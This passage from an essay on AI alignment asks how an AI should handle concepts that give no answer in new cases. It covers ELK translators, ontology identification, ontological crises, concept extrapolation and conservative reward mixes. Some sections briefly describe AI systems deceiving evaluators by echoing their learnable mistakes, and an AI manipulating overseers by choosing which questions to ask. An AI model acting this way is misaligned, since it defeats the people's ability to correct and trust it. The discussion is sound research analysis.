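The other reason is that narrow elicitation may be enough to make powerful AI safe. On this view, AI systems have to keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, and people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Christiano and colleagues sketch how this could guide an AI's choices. The question "How good are the consequences of this action?" is far too broad for narrow elicitation, so a person instead asks what would happen to them over the next day under each plan, and picks the future self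 they would most trust to decide. They might pick one who got fed over one who missed a meal. That future self picks a successor in the same way, and so on, until someone far down the chain understands the questions the first person couldn't. Each choice in the chain is meant to need only mundane facts.

The plan depends on Christiano and colleagues' claim that, in a world that is going well, nobody has to settle borderline cases to tell whether people are safe. If it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, they argue, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to get the unclear cases right.

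This is more convincing for "alive" than for the other two words. Whether someone with slightly raised blood pressure is healthy may already have no definite answer, and nobody should treat that as a warning. The warning is informative when the sharpenings of a concept agree throughout E, the set of states that people have met, and first disagree in a new state. We learn little from it when people already use the concept loosely, as they may with "the same AI". Even a genuine warning shows only that the state is unusual, and a traveller might still have good reasons to step into the teletransporter.

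The lack of a warning doesn't guarantee safety either. Christiano and colleagues imagine people breathing air whose pressure or composition is slightly wrong. They have no obvious trouble at first but slowly deteriorate, and by the time it matters the effects are too subtle for an outside observer to recognise. Nobody ever finds it unclear whether these people are alive and well. The suggested precaution is to keep people, where possible, in conditions like those they are adapted to. That is sensible advice, but it comes from general caution about novelty, not from an ambiguous answer.

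### Asking why the chair looks the same

Narrow elicitation can also get useful answers about a borderline case without settling it. Suppose a predicted video shows people living ordinary, healthy lives. Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know why it looks like that. The expected explanation is that the AI met people's needs, they carried on as usual, and working cameras recorded them. But the camera might be pointing at a film. The people might be automata or actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In all of these alternatives, someone has to work to make the video look normal. A film, for example, could show almost anything, so someone must have made it show people going about their business.

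The report applies this idea to the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks until none of the originals is left. Its version uses a chair and an AI that describes the world as fundamental fields that change all the time. Someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI may have no use for lasting objects in its own predictions, but it should still say yes, because "it is the same chair" is how people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. The two questions come apart when somebody interferes:

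| What happened between 7:05 and 7:06 | Is it the same chair? | Does it look the same because nothing has happened to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Yes | Yes |
| Someone swapped it for a lookalike | No | No |
| Someone replaced it one tiny piece at a time | No definite answer | No |

The right-hand column has an answer in the last row because the sharpenings of "the same chair" agree about what happened during that minute and differ only about which events a chair can survive. It is likewise unclear whether the diamond that a machine took apart and rebuilt overnight is the owner's diamond, but it definitely didn't sit undisturbed on its pedestal.

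The AI only has to avoid endorsing the ordinary story when that story is false. It doesn't have to describe the interference, which might involve technology that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it happened by chance" or "something beyond your ken happened" as an answer.

Suppose someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms would count. If the person instead wants one picked from a strawberry plant, it may be unclear what counts as a plant, since the AI could have assembled something with the right DNA. So they ask where the plant came from, and the answer should be a seed from another strawberry plant. If they keep asking, they reach a plant that was alive before the AI did anything strange, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant. If the AI assembled the fruit on the plate, this explanation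 fails at the first step, because the fruit was not picked from a plant.

This doesn't settle whether the assembled fruit is a strawberry. Someone who requires a strawberry to have an ordinary history has in effect chosen a strict sharpening of the concept, which rejects the assembled fruit even if it matches a grown one atom for atom. That choice is safe for someone worried about deception, but too strict for someone who only wants to eat the fruit.

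Miasma is harder because the human explanation is false. Christiano and colleagues say they would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample to a method, since the theory isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements, and they regard the right behaviour as a problem for philosophy more than for machine learning. They still want the AI to say that miasma was present when a virus made the guests ill and absent when a poisoner did, because the virus usually causes the pattern that people call miasma, while the poisoner, who worked from the guest list, produced the same pattern by coincidence. So an explanation can be wrong about the details and still direct the AI to the right cause, though nobody has said how wrong it can be before this stops working.

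Asking why someone did something exposes interference only where people already had an explanation that the interference makes false. In a last example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. People have no explanation for such a choice beyond randomness, so Christiano and colleagues would let the AI answer "randomness". Then Alice asks for the capital of France. A machine that has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts computes "Paris" and makes him say it. The explanation "he learned it at school" would now be unambiguously wrong, because people have a model of why someone knows a capital city. Someone who steered Bob entirely through choices that everyone considers random would go undetected, a danger the report treats separately as subtle manipulation.

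### From one new answer to all of them

Narrow elicitation assumes that the translator will remain reliable beyond the cases people can check, wherever the question has an answer. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong responding to ARC's request for feedback, questions whether anything could do this safely. Automated ontology identification means using an algorithm to find human concepts inside an AI's world model from a limited set of labelled examples.

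Let A be the set of cases in which a question has a yes-or-no answer, and let K be an easy set, a part of A that people can recognise and label perfectly. For the SmartVault, K might contain the plans that use only one actuator. The write-up sets two requirements for the translator:

- It is conservative if it never returns "yes" when the true answer is "no". The opposite mistake is permissible.
- It is helpful relative to K if it returns "yes" in at least one case outside K.

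Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A translator that always returns "no" is conservative, and one that always returns "yes" is helpful as long as there is a case outside K. To meet both, a translator must generalise a little while remaining completely safe.

The write-up also assumes that the algorithm is given a predictor whose intermediate calculations contain enough information for some simple function to give conservative and helpful answers. Suppose a network translates Hungarian essays into English, and we want to know whether an essay is about astrology. People can label essays written in a child's vocabulary. If one of the network's neurons is active only when the topic is astrology, even in difficult essays that never use the word, then reading that neuron would be enough. Without some such assumption, the task could be impossible, since the predictor might be just a giant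 lookup table.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. People label the cases in the first easy set, K₀.
2. From these labels and a suitable predictor, the algorithm finds a translator. Let B₁ be the set of cases in which it returns "yes". Since it is conservative, the answer in all of them really is yes. Since it is helpful, at least one of them lies outside K₀.
3. These new answers are as certain as the human labels, so they can join the training data. The new easy set is K₁ = K₀ ∪ B₁.
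4. The algorithm starts again from K₁ with a new predictor, perhaps one trained on different sensors. In general, Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∪ Bₙ₊₁.
5. Suppose that a suitable predictor is available as long as any case outside the easy set has the answer yes. Then the process cannot settle until no such case is left. At that point, a system that returns "yes" whenever the human labels from K₀ or any of its translators do is right about every case in A.

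So a method that must generalise by only one case at a time seems to end up answering everything. The write-up gives this as a reason to doubt that such a method exists, but it doesn't derive a formal contradiction or show that the process ever reaches its end point.

A reader's comment shows how the rounds could go on forever without the system learning anything about astrology. Suppose K₀ contains only essays below a certain length. In each round, the new translator removes one blank space from the end of an essay and hands the rest to the previous translator, so every round settles some longer essays that the last one couldn't. One of the write-up's authors conceded the point and suggested requiring each round to solve some percentage of the remaining cases.

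Step 3 is also very sensitive to error. If each round has a 99% chance of being free of mistakes, independently of the others, the chance that 69 rounds are all correct is about one half. Another reader worked through the example of a vault with 20 on-off actuators, which allow about a million plans, half of them safe. If the process certifies one plan at a time and makes a mistake on average once in every 1,024 plans, its chance of finishing without a mistake is about 1 in 10²²³. The author's remedy was to train several translators and accept a "yes" only when all of them agree. If two translators each wrongly approve 1% of unsafe plans and their errors are independent, both will approve only 1 in 10,000 unsafe plans. But they might easily make the same mistakes, even if one learns from cameras and the other from microphones.

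Several readers objected that repetition cannot create information, because everything the system can justifiably conclude from the labels was implicit in them from the start. The author agreed, but replied that the rounds might only work out what the labels imply, and that nobody knows how far those implications extend. The most useful suggestion was to let confidence fall as the translator moves away from the labelled cases, since the paradox arises only because step 3 treats the system's guesses as equal to the original labels. The author approved of this answer, and it does seem to block the inference from one new case to all of them. A translator whose confidence falls will stop at some point, though it could still stop in the wrong place.

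### The mirror-imaged dog

That second worry doesn't depend on the five steps. When people meet a situation that their concepts don't fit, they revise the concepts, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to do it. In the write-up's example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have adjusted their categories in several ways, and they chose one based on their goals.

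If a translator keeps applying the old concept in a new situation, it makes the organisers' kind of choice for them. To stop, it must recognise that people would want to reconsider the concept in that situation. According to the write-up, both require knowledge of people's values. But the training data was meant to contain only factual questions, such as whether a diamond is in a vault, so it is unclear where the translator would get that knowledge.

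In the comments, the author illustrates the problem with a robot surgeon and a pet dog. One possible plan would turn the dog's body into its mirror image. Every organ would work perfectly, but many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the dog's body would now have the wrong form of each. The dog would starve because it couldn't live on any food on Earth. Someone who asked only "Is the dog healthy?" might be told yes, although asking "Will the dog be able to eat?" would reveal the problem.

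Now suppose the plan turns the diamond in the vault into its mirror image instead. The owner would hardly care. Moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond is harmless too. So a translator should extend "healthy" to a rotated dog but not to a mirror-imaged one, while for "the diamond is in the vault" it can allow both changes. The author concludes that a translator needs to know what people value about dogs and diamonds to tell which changes go too far. Forbidding mirror-imaging outright would not remove that need, because there would always be another example.

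Plain facts explain part of the difference. Mirroring a dog changes how its body interacts with everything it eats, whereas mirroring a diamond changes hardly any of its effects on its surroundings. (Diamond's crystal structure is its own mirror image, so only the stone's outline and the pattern of its flaws would differ.) An AI with a good world model could notice this without knowing what people want, but it would still have to decide which effects are important. A jeweller who identifies stones from a map of their flaws might no longer recognise this one, and that could matter to an insurer even if it didn't to the owner.

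The dog example also shows a problem with treating ambiguity as a warning. If the people labelling the training cases have never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules, nothing about the dog will seem unclear to them. They will label it healthy, and when they examine its dead body a few days later, they will find normal organs. The question is unclear only to someone who understands what happened, and that is the person narrow elicitation refers to. So the translator has to work out what would puzzle its users if they knew more, rather than wait for them to be puzzled.

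Asking why the dog looks well helps up to a point. The answer is not "because nothing has happened to it". But that is also true after an ordinary operation that went perfectly, since surgery is supposed to change the patient. The question suits a vault, where success means that nothing happens. When the task is to change something, people also need to know whether the change was the one they wanted.

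### What survives the replies

Readers of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raised three further objections that bear on knowing where to stop.

One idea was that a true answer doesn't have to exist in every case. A translator can recognise the easy cases, solve some hard but unambiguous ones, and report "ambiguous" for the rest, including the rebuilt diamond. A planner that looks for a definite "yes, the diamond is safe" will then avoid any case without one. Similarly, an AI can make sure nobody is burning in a volcano without being able to classify every possible arrangement of molecules as a person or not.

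This seems right as a policy for a planner, but it requires a stronger definition of "conservative". A rule against saying "yes" when the true answer is "no" doesn't rule out a "yes" about the rebuilt diamond, because that question has no true answer. The natural repair is to let the translator return "yes" only if every sharpening gives "yes". However, "ambiguous" would cover everything the translator declines to settle, including clear questions that are too hard for it, so the owner couldn't tell from the label whether the problem was in the translation or the concept.

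Another reader noticed that the set of cases, A, seems to change during the argument. At first A contains only cases in which the question has an objective answer. A system that answers everything in that set has done something impressive but hasn't extended any concept to unclear cases. Later the write-up treats the same system as if it also settled cases whose meaning depends on people's goals. A would then have to include those cases, which makes it much harder to believe that a suitable predictor is always available. This objection defeats the claim that a successful method would end up deciding unclear cases for people, but it doesn't explain how a translator would recognise that a case is outside A. A planner searches through all sorts of plans, and nothing marks the ones whose outcomes fall outside the set.

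The third proposal was that some extensions of the training cases are definitely safe. The simplest are logical consequences, such as concluding that the diamond is in the vault once people have established that it is in the left half of the vault. The reader suggested that some fairly weak assumptions could extend this safe region well beyond the labelled cases, though not to every case. In many cases it is clear what it would mean for the diamond to be there, but people can't see whether it is. Logic alone won't settle most of these. No set of labelled episodes entails the right answer about a thief who uses a completely new method, so the answer has to rest on the additional assumptions, and someone has to show that they are safe.

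None of the replies fully explains how the translator would learn when to stop. All the sharpenings of a concept give the same answer in easy cases, so we can't tell from the labels on those cases which sharpenings belong to the concept or where they will disagree. For example, "has sound organs" and "can live on ordinary food" pick out almost the same dogs, but they give different answers for a mirror-imaged dog. Another commenter suggested that a system could notice when two such features separate and refuse to judge. That is a good idea, but every new case separates some features that used to go together. If all the unlicensed pilots in the data happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, the system would need a reason to ignore their names.

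Still, the translator needs less than a full account of human values. Suppose it has a list of possible sharpenings of a concept and answers "yes" only when the concept applies under all of them. Adding an item to the list can turn a "yes" into a refusal but never the reverse. If the list for "healthy" includes an irrelevant requirement that the dog face north, the translator will refuse to approve many healthy dogs. If the list omits the ability to live on ordinary food, the translator may approve the mirror-imaged dog. So an overlong list is safe, though sometimes useless, and the danger is a missing item. Avoiding that takes some knowledge of what people care about, but not a decision about how they should resolve every unclear case.

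The knowledge also doesn't have to come from the labels. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that understands everything relevant about how people use language, including how they discuss hypothetical cases. Such an AI could predict that a dog owner who heard about the food problem would hesitate to call the dog healthy. This answers the write-up's puzzle about where the information could come from, because the predictor may have learned it along with everything else about the world. It is still difficult to get the AI to use that information honestly, which is the problem the translator was supposed to solve.

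### Where "ambiguous" would fit in the formal problem

The mathematical version of ELK by Friedl and colleagues does not allow for unanswerable questions. Every question is about a variable that has a value, and an honest answer is whichever value the AI considers most probable. Suppose an AI that reports on the weather gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each. Its honest answer is that the sun is shining, the same answer it would give if it were certain. This version therefore leaves out "I don't know" as well as "there is no answer".

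For the rebuilt diamond, the variable "this is the original diamond" would have to be either true or false. If the AI gave each a probability of one half, both answers would count as honest, as with a coin that has landed out of sight. Friedl and colleagues themselves wonder what an honest answer could be when nothing in the AI's world model corresponds to a question's variable.

One could try to extend the model by giving the variable a third value, "indeterminate". The variable would then depend on how people use words as well as on what is in the vault, so the model would have to include the speakers. Someone would also have to decide where "indeterminate" begins, which may be unclear too. If all this can be done and the model's technical conditions still hold, the theorem about evaluators who make learnable mistakes would apply to the third value as well. If the evaluator predictably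 marks mirror-imaged dogs as healthy during training, an AI that performs optimally will learn to call them healthy, even if its best guess is that the question has no answer.

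## Extending the concept to the new case

Refusing to say whether a concept applies to a new case works only while nobody has to act on the answer. A surgeon waiting for a donor heart needs to know whether the donor is dead, and "ambiguous" doesn't help. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept Extrapolation* that before the twentieth century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart. This was easy to check, and permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and still have the patient walking the next day. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

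People extended the concept of death to the new case, and now usually define death by the state of the brain. If medicine learns to rebuild brains, they will have to extend the concept again. This example illustrates the view that when a concept gives no answer, we need a new version that keeps as much of the old meaning as possible.

### A goal that no longer fits the world model

An AI may need to extend its concepts to new cases whenever its world model changes. Its goal may refer to states or objects in that model, also called its ontology. If the AI replaces the model, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. Wei Dai (2012) gave the example of a robot that collects spare change around the house. When a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics, the robot crashes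 because its goal takes a list of household objects as input and the new model provides none. Dai suggested that people avoid this by keeping their everyday concepts and consulting physics only when they need it, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles are pain.

De Blanc's solution is a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If U scores the old states, then U(φ(s)) scores a new state s. A computer searches for φ and a reverse map together, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible and both predict the same observations.

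In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent goes there, as anyone would expect. But φ splits the new middle square between two old ones, with a weight of 0.503 on the second and 0.496 on the third.

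This doesn't affect the agent's goal, but it would if the goal were to stand in the left half of the corridor. The four old squares would then score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the five new ones would score 1, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The 0.503 looks like a probability, but the agent may know exactly which square it is on. The original concept of "the left half" didn't specify whether a middle square counts. De Blanc's method treats the clear and unclear squares alike, and its output doesn't mark the 0.503 as a gap in the concept.

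### Heat, fireplaces and chillies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, proposed a default rule for such crises in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. (A utility function scores outcomes by how good they are.) Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and wanted the outside world to be warm, not just to feel warm to them. Then scientists discover that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the random motion of particles. Some people despair because they think this means the universe contains only particles and no real heat.

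Yudkowsky replies that the heat is still in the warm water, and people have now learned what it is made of. By default, if something people value turns out to consist of particles in motion, they should value the motion as they valued the original thing. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it.

Finding heat in a model of particles is a translation problem with a natural answer, which is the particles' motion. Particles that move fast enough break the bonds in ice, and faster particles pass motion to slower ones when they collide, which is why heat flows from hot things to cold ones. This one quantity explains nearly everything people said about heat, and no other quantity in the model explains nearly as much.

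Even so, what people value helps select that answer. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an alignment researcher, says the old idea of temperature has two direct descendants, the quantity in physics and the feeling of hot or cold. The two differ when someone with a fever shivers in a warm room. Yudkowsky's story rules out the feeling by stipulating that people want the world itself to be warm.

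Suppose people had always valued the "heat" of fireplaces and the "heat" of chilli peppers as one thing, warmth. A chilli at room temperature has no more disordered kinetic energy than a cucumber, so it isn't warm if that energy is what "warmth" means, but it is warm if the word means whatever produces a burning sensation. People could decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, which Arbital treats as the default. They could also stop valuing chillies, or change how they feel about both. They already know how fireplaces and chillies work, so learning more physics wouldn't settle the choice.

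Yudkowsky adds that people sometimes need to go back a step before they extend a concept. If they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had come to value the fluid, it would be silly to look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that. They should return to the good feelings about warmth that they had before the false theory. The right response is less clear for Alice, who believes in private property and starts to worry when she learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the public atmosphere. Her theory didn't rest on a factual mistake about atoms. She could keep it and accept that she owns a changing set of atoms, or she could start again from her feelings about ownership and reward. Yudkowsky lists several rules for choosing between these options and regards none as obviously right.

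Yudkowsky admits that his argument has a larger gap. Even after the concept of heat is translated into physics, people still have to decide whether to go on caring about it. Someone confused about heat could resolve the confusion by valuing kinetic energy, or by ceasing to care about warmth at all. A person who had fully adopted either position would be consistent and have no wish to change, so a desire for consistency can't select between them. Yudkowsky can only appeal to the confused person's sense that it would be foolish to end up valuing nothing.

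Dai was less confident that people could make such a transition without making arbitrary choices. Evolution built human world models piecemeal, and there may be no translation of them principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary moral choices.

### Features that used to go together

According to Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features. When those features stop correlating, the label applies less well, which they call model splintering. They call extending the concept to such cases concept extrapolation. Splintering covers both broken translations and indeterminate concepts, because the features can stop correlating whether or not people know which one they meant.

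Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* applies this to goals. An AI receives a set of situations labelled with rewards, and several reward functions fit all the labels. The reward has splintered if those functions give very different results in other situations. For example, an AI might learn to make people happy from a survey in which they click "I'm happy with that interaction". At first, the people who click also smile. Later, some smiling people leave before the survey, and some bored people click at random.

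That case is easy because both the smile and the click were only signs of a feeling. Someone with frozen face muscles can't smile but can certainly be happy. People with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, are harder to classify. Happiness has normally come with a continuous memory of one's life, so nobody had to decide whether the memory was part of happiness. Armstrong would count these people as happy but not a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever, though he describes both as judgement calls.

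In the amnesia example, someone who laughs with a friend in the afternoon is surely happy at that moment, even if they forget it by evening. The sharpenings of "happy" more plausibly differ over whether that person is having a happy year.

Either way, the choice has consequences that a dictionary definition doesn't. If an AI's goal is to increase happiness and its designers decide that people with amnesia lack "true happiness", the AI may freely sacrifice those people's happiness for other goals.

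Armstrong suggests first asking why people value happiness, which favours the inner feeling over the smile. If that isn't enough, the AI can use people's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences), such as a wish to be consistent or to respect individuals. But meta-preferences can also be ambiguous, and may support different extensions depending on how someone presents the problem. In that case, Armstrong says, we might accept that several extensions are possible and that we will never "learn" anything more, and take a cautious mixture of those extensions.

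This is the clearest statement of indeterminacy in Armstrong's work on splintering, but "never" may be too strong. Someone's preference might change with the framing only because they haven't thought for long enough. Sider allowed that a new thought experiment could break the tie between theories of the person, and a new argument could do the same here. Armstrong's claim is safest when limited to cases in which people have heard the arguments and their preference still changes with the framing.

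### The conservative mix

Suppose an AI has learned its goal from videos of happy people. Its two candidates for what its designers wanted are R₁, the number of happy people, and R₂, the number of videos of happy people. It has 100 units of resources, and can produce happy people using 10 units each or videos using 1 unit each.

If the AI maximises the plain sum R₁ + R₂, it spends its whole budget on 100 videos and creates no happy people, because each unit of budget produces either one video or a tenth of a happy person.

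Armstrong's conservative mix adds the logarithms instead. Let p be the number of people and v the number of videos. The AI maximises

log(R₁) + log(R₂) = log(p) + log(v), where 10p + v = 100.

A logarithm flattens as its input grows, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. An extra unit of budget adds 1/(10p) if spent on people and 1/v if spent on videos. At the best point these are equal, so v = 10p. The AI therefore spends half its budget on each and produces 5 happy people and 50 videos. It never abandons either candidate, because the logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero.

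The log mix also avoids the plain sum's dependence on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the AI scored each happy person as 20 points instead of 1, the plain sum would switch from favouring 100 videos to favouring 10 people. The log mix wouldn't change, because multiplying a reward by 20 only adds a constant to its logarithm. Maximising the sum of the logarithms is equivalent to maximising the product R₁ × R₂. *The Geometric Expectation* notes that people usually present Nash bargaining, a standard solution for two parties dividing the gains from a deal, as maximising a product like this. The log mix in effect divides the budget between the readings of the goal as if they were parties to such a deal.

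The same numbers illustrate Armstrong's test for splintering. Let V(R) be the highest score that the AI could achieve on R if it pursued nothing else. With equal weights, one way to write the test is

½V(R₁) + ½V(R₂) − V(½R₁ + ½R₂) = 5 + 50 − 50 = 5.

The result can't be negative, and it is zero if one plan is best for both candidates. It therefore measures how much the disagreement matters to the AI's choices. But it would be 5 whether the designers knew which goal they wanted or had no settled view.

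Armstrong told AXRP that the conservative mix is more a placeholder than a full method. It works tolerably when the AI can pursue both candidate goals at once, as with human flourishing and paperclips, but fails when they oppose each other, as when one rewards happiness and the other suffering. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked about a man who might always want a high bank balance, or might want one only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Once the record is that long, no compromise suits both readings. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal unless something in the man's behaviour or beliefs suggested it, much as scientists ignore the possibility that gravity will reverse next Tuesday.

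The mix also depends on how many candidates there are. Suppose the AI considers happy people and nine kinds of video as ten separate candidate goals. With equal weights, each gets a tenth of the budget, which is enough for one happy person and 90 videos in total. An irrelevant sharpening only makes a cautious translator give fewer useful answers, but an irrelevant candidate in the log mix takes resources from the goal people actually had. Splitting "happy people" into variants too could offset this, but the result would then depend on how the AI counts variants.

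### One formula for two problems

The designers who supplied the videos presumably wanted happy people, and they could say so. Suppose asking them uses 10 of the AI's 100 units of resources. The AI can then produce 9 happy people with the remaining 90, which is better by the designers' standard than the 5 it would produce by mixing. If it used the same 10 to ask whether people with amnesia are truly happy, it might get only an answer that different wording would have reversed.

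| What the AI does | Happy people | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the plain sum | 0 | 100 |
| Maximises the log mix | 5 | 50 |
| Pays 10 to ask, and hears "people" | 9 | 0 |
| Picks one reading arbitrarily | 10 or 0 | 0 or 100 |

So an AI needs to know which problem it has before it uses the mix. In an exchange about uncertain rewards, Armstrong agreed that things go wrong if an AI in a learning process acts as if it weren't in one.

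One could try to keep a single formula by weighting each candidate. If the AI is 99% confident that the designers wanted people, a weighted log mix spends 99 on people and 1 on videos, producing 9.9 people and one video. The weights change as the AI learns. But if the concept is indeterminate, no fact about the case should change them, and it is unclear what a weight of one half measures.

Armstrong defends weighted averages in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. Under one cautious alternative, an AI maximises whichever score is currently worst. If one score is already very bad, the AI can end up giving up almost any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of improving it. Armstrong argues that anyone with a good reason for such a rule can state what they fear and how bad it would be, then include that in the average. This is persuasive if the trade-offs exist and people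 can estimate them. But if a concept is indeterminate, the right trade-off between its readings may be indeterminate too.

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, J. Robert G. Williams (2014) rejects the compromise. He argues that when it is indeterminate which outcome an act will have, a rational person picks a resolution at random, and that pick constrains their later choices. Suppose a traveller must decide before entering the teletransporter whether to keep some money for the person on Mars or give it to family on Earth. The compromise would divide the money. On Williams's account, the traveller could treat the trip as survival and keep all the money, but couldn't later treat the trip as death to collect on a life insurance policy.

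The constraint prevents people from switching readings whenever it suits them. An arbitrary choice is reasonable when only the traveller could be harmed by it, but much less acceptable when a powerful AI chooses for everyone with amnesia. If the AI picks the reading that excludes them, they lose everything the other reading would have protected, so the case for a compromise is stronger there.

### Decision or discovery

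Some cases of concept extrapolation are more open than others to the complaint that they present a decision as a discovery. As de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, human values have a generative rational structure, so an AI can infer some of them from others as well as from behaviour. Someone who fears death because it would end their experiences and plans has no reason to fear an hour with a stopped heart if they recover. An AI could predict their view of heart surgery before anyone had performed it, and it would have discovered something about them.

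A similar answer applies to *The Specification Trap* (2025), which argues that new conditions can split the meaning of a value word in ways that more preference data won't repair, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. Its example is an AI trained to value "transparency", understood as explaining its reasoning clearly. Once an AI can invent plausible explanations, a clear explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Ratings of clarity alone would miss this split. But most people who wanted clear explanations wanted true ones, and would say so if someone explained the difference. The old data fails in this case even though what users want may be definite.

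Other cases offer less to discover. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) imagines an AI whose programmer believed that only people who exist now matter morally. The programmer thought in Newton's terms, in which "now" means the same everywhere, and has since died. According to relativity, two observers who move at different speeds disagree about what is happening now in a distant place, by roughly

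vd/c²

where v is the difference in their speeds, d is the distance and c is the speed of light. The Earth's rotation carries a computer on the equator at about 465 metres per second. For a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, that is enough to move the computer's "now" by up to four years in one direction and then, half a day later, in the other. A child born there could gain and lose moral importance every day.

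The AI could accept this, since its own "now" is the closest match to the programmer's criterion. It could adopt a standard clock for the whole universe, or count only people whose births it could already have observed. It could also work out why the programmer held the view and serve that purpose in some other way. The post describes all the options as somewhat counterintuitive and doesn't claim to show that any is wrong. The programmer never had to choose between the wording of the principle and its purpose, so there may be no choice for the AI to discover.

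An extension can also look inevitable afterwards. Armstrong told AXRP that one of his favourite successes is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He sees a fairly straight line between them, although the result contradicts what the original writers intended. Yet he also calls legal equality a construction, and says that people who started again from their raw feelings about fairness might build something quite different. Wilson's islanders found their extension of "bird" natural whichever one they had made. So people's sense that they have discovered what a word meant all along is weak evidence that they have.

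### Who may extend a concept

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected to the search for a general method of matching one world model to another. Demski argued that how to carry a value into a new model depends on the preferences of whoever holds the value, so nobody should impose a method from outside. People often find that something they valued isn't part of the real world, and an AI should learn what response they would endorse, which may differ from how they usually respond.

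The five-square corridor supports this. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so everyone who wants to be in the left half gets the same 0.503 for the middle square. But one person may have wanted the left half in order to stay within a step of a door at the left-hand end, which makes the middle square too far away. Another may have wanted to avoid the two squares nearest the right-hand end, so the middle square is fine. Both described the same half of the old corridor, and only their reasons differ. Someone with no reason that bears on the middle square has to decide whether to count it as part of the left half.

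A reply to Demski argued that a general method probably exists for most cases and could report an error in the rest, such as ghosts, where there is no obviously correct way to proceed. The two positions are fairly compatible, since a general method could find heat among the particles without asking anyone, while the answer for chillies would depend on people's preferences.

Whose preferences should count depends on whom the concept affects. The owner of a rebuilt diamond can reasonably decide alone whether it is the same diamond, unless someone else, such as an insurer, has a stake in the answer. Definitions of death affect everyone, and Franklin and colleagues observe that parliaments already spend much of their time clarifying concepts when new situations arise. A legislature can be wrong about medicine, but if it settles a truly open question, people can hold it responsible for its choice,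 which they can't do if an AI reports the same choice as a finding. People with amnesia should also have a say in whether their happiness counts, which a vote among people with ordinary memories wouldn't guarantee.

An AI that asks people to decide may still control the decision. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong considers an AI that could ask either of two questions, knowing that the answers would support very different goals. By choosing the question, it comes close to choosing its own goal and getting people to approve it. Armstrong suggests training the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions so that it prefers the honest ones. But a capable AI might eventually be able to get either answer with questions that all pass as honest. Armstrong expects that people would then have nothing left to teach it, and that it would extend their values by its own judgement.

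If the concept is indeterminate, another option is for the AI to show people both questions and the answer it expects them to give to each. They would then know that their answer depends on the wording, and could choose a definition on other grounds.

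## Views that deny there are two separate problems

It makes sense to refuse to answer a question, or to extend a concept to cover it, only if the question doesn't already have an answer. Epistemicists, the philosophers who think "child" has an exact but hidden boundary, hold that such questions always have one. Other philosophers and some alignment researchers expect questions without answers to be rare, because the world determines what most words refer to. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine rejected the distinction for the opposite reason. He argued that there is no fact about which translation of a language is right, and if that is so, a translator can't choose the wrong one.

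### A hidden boundary for every word

The case for epistemicism starts from an ancient puzzle. A one-day-old human is a child. If one more day never ends a childhood, then a two-day-old is a child too, and so on up to someone 36,500 days old, or about 100 years. That conclusion is false, so by standard logic childhood must end on a particular day.

Timothy Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, holds that a vague sentence about a borderline case is true or false, and that people cannot know which. The main attraction of this view is that it keeps standard logic, which is simple and has worked well everywhere else. The account in terms of sharpenings awkwardly makes "There is a last day of childhood" true, because every sharpening has one, even though no particular day is the last on all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the complaint that people who assert this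 sentence then add that they don't really mean there is a sharp threshold.

Wright (1995) argues in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists must also explain why nobody can find the boundaries. Williamson's explanation is that a boundary depends on how all speakers use the word, and a slight change in usage would move it. Suppose someone calls a person a child on the last day of childhood. The statement is true, but if people had used "child" slightly differently, the same words would have been false. The speaker was right by luck, so they didn't know that the person was a child. People can know that someone is a child only if that person would still count as one a day later.

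For the rebuilt diamond, the set C then lists the meanings that speakers can't tell apart from the one correct sharpening, so the owner with the full log of atoms is still missing a fact.

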